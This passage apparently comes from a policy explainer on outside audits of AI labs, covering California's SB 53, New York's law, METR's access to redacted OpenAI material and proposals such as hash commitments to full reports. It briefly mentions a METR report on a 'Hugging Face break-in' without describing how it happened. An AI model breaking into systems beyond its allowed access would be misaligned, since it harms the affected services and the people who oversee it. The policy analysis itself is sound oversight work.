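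Lawmakers in California and New York considered requiring outside audits. A draft of SB 53 analysed by the California State Assembly would have required yearly audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York dropped them too.

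Assessors' access and right to publish therefore depend mainly on agreements with the labs. OpenAI could redact METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, but METR had seen the removed text, which makes its assurance that the cuts hid nothing important valuable. An assessor can't give the same assurance about material outside the agreed scope, because it never saw that material.

California's SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger. Such an employee could report that a lab had redacted a weak result to mislead the public, without waiting for an investigation. New York's final act has no similar protection, according to MultiState.

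States could make redactions easier to check without making labs publish anything dangerous. They could require a lab to give the regulator the full text when it publishes the redacted one, and to restore product names once users have had time to install the patches. A lab could also publish a hash commitment to the full version, so that an investigator who obtained the document years later could confirm that it hadn't been changed.
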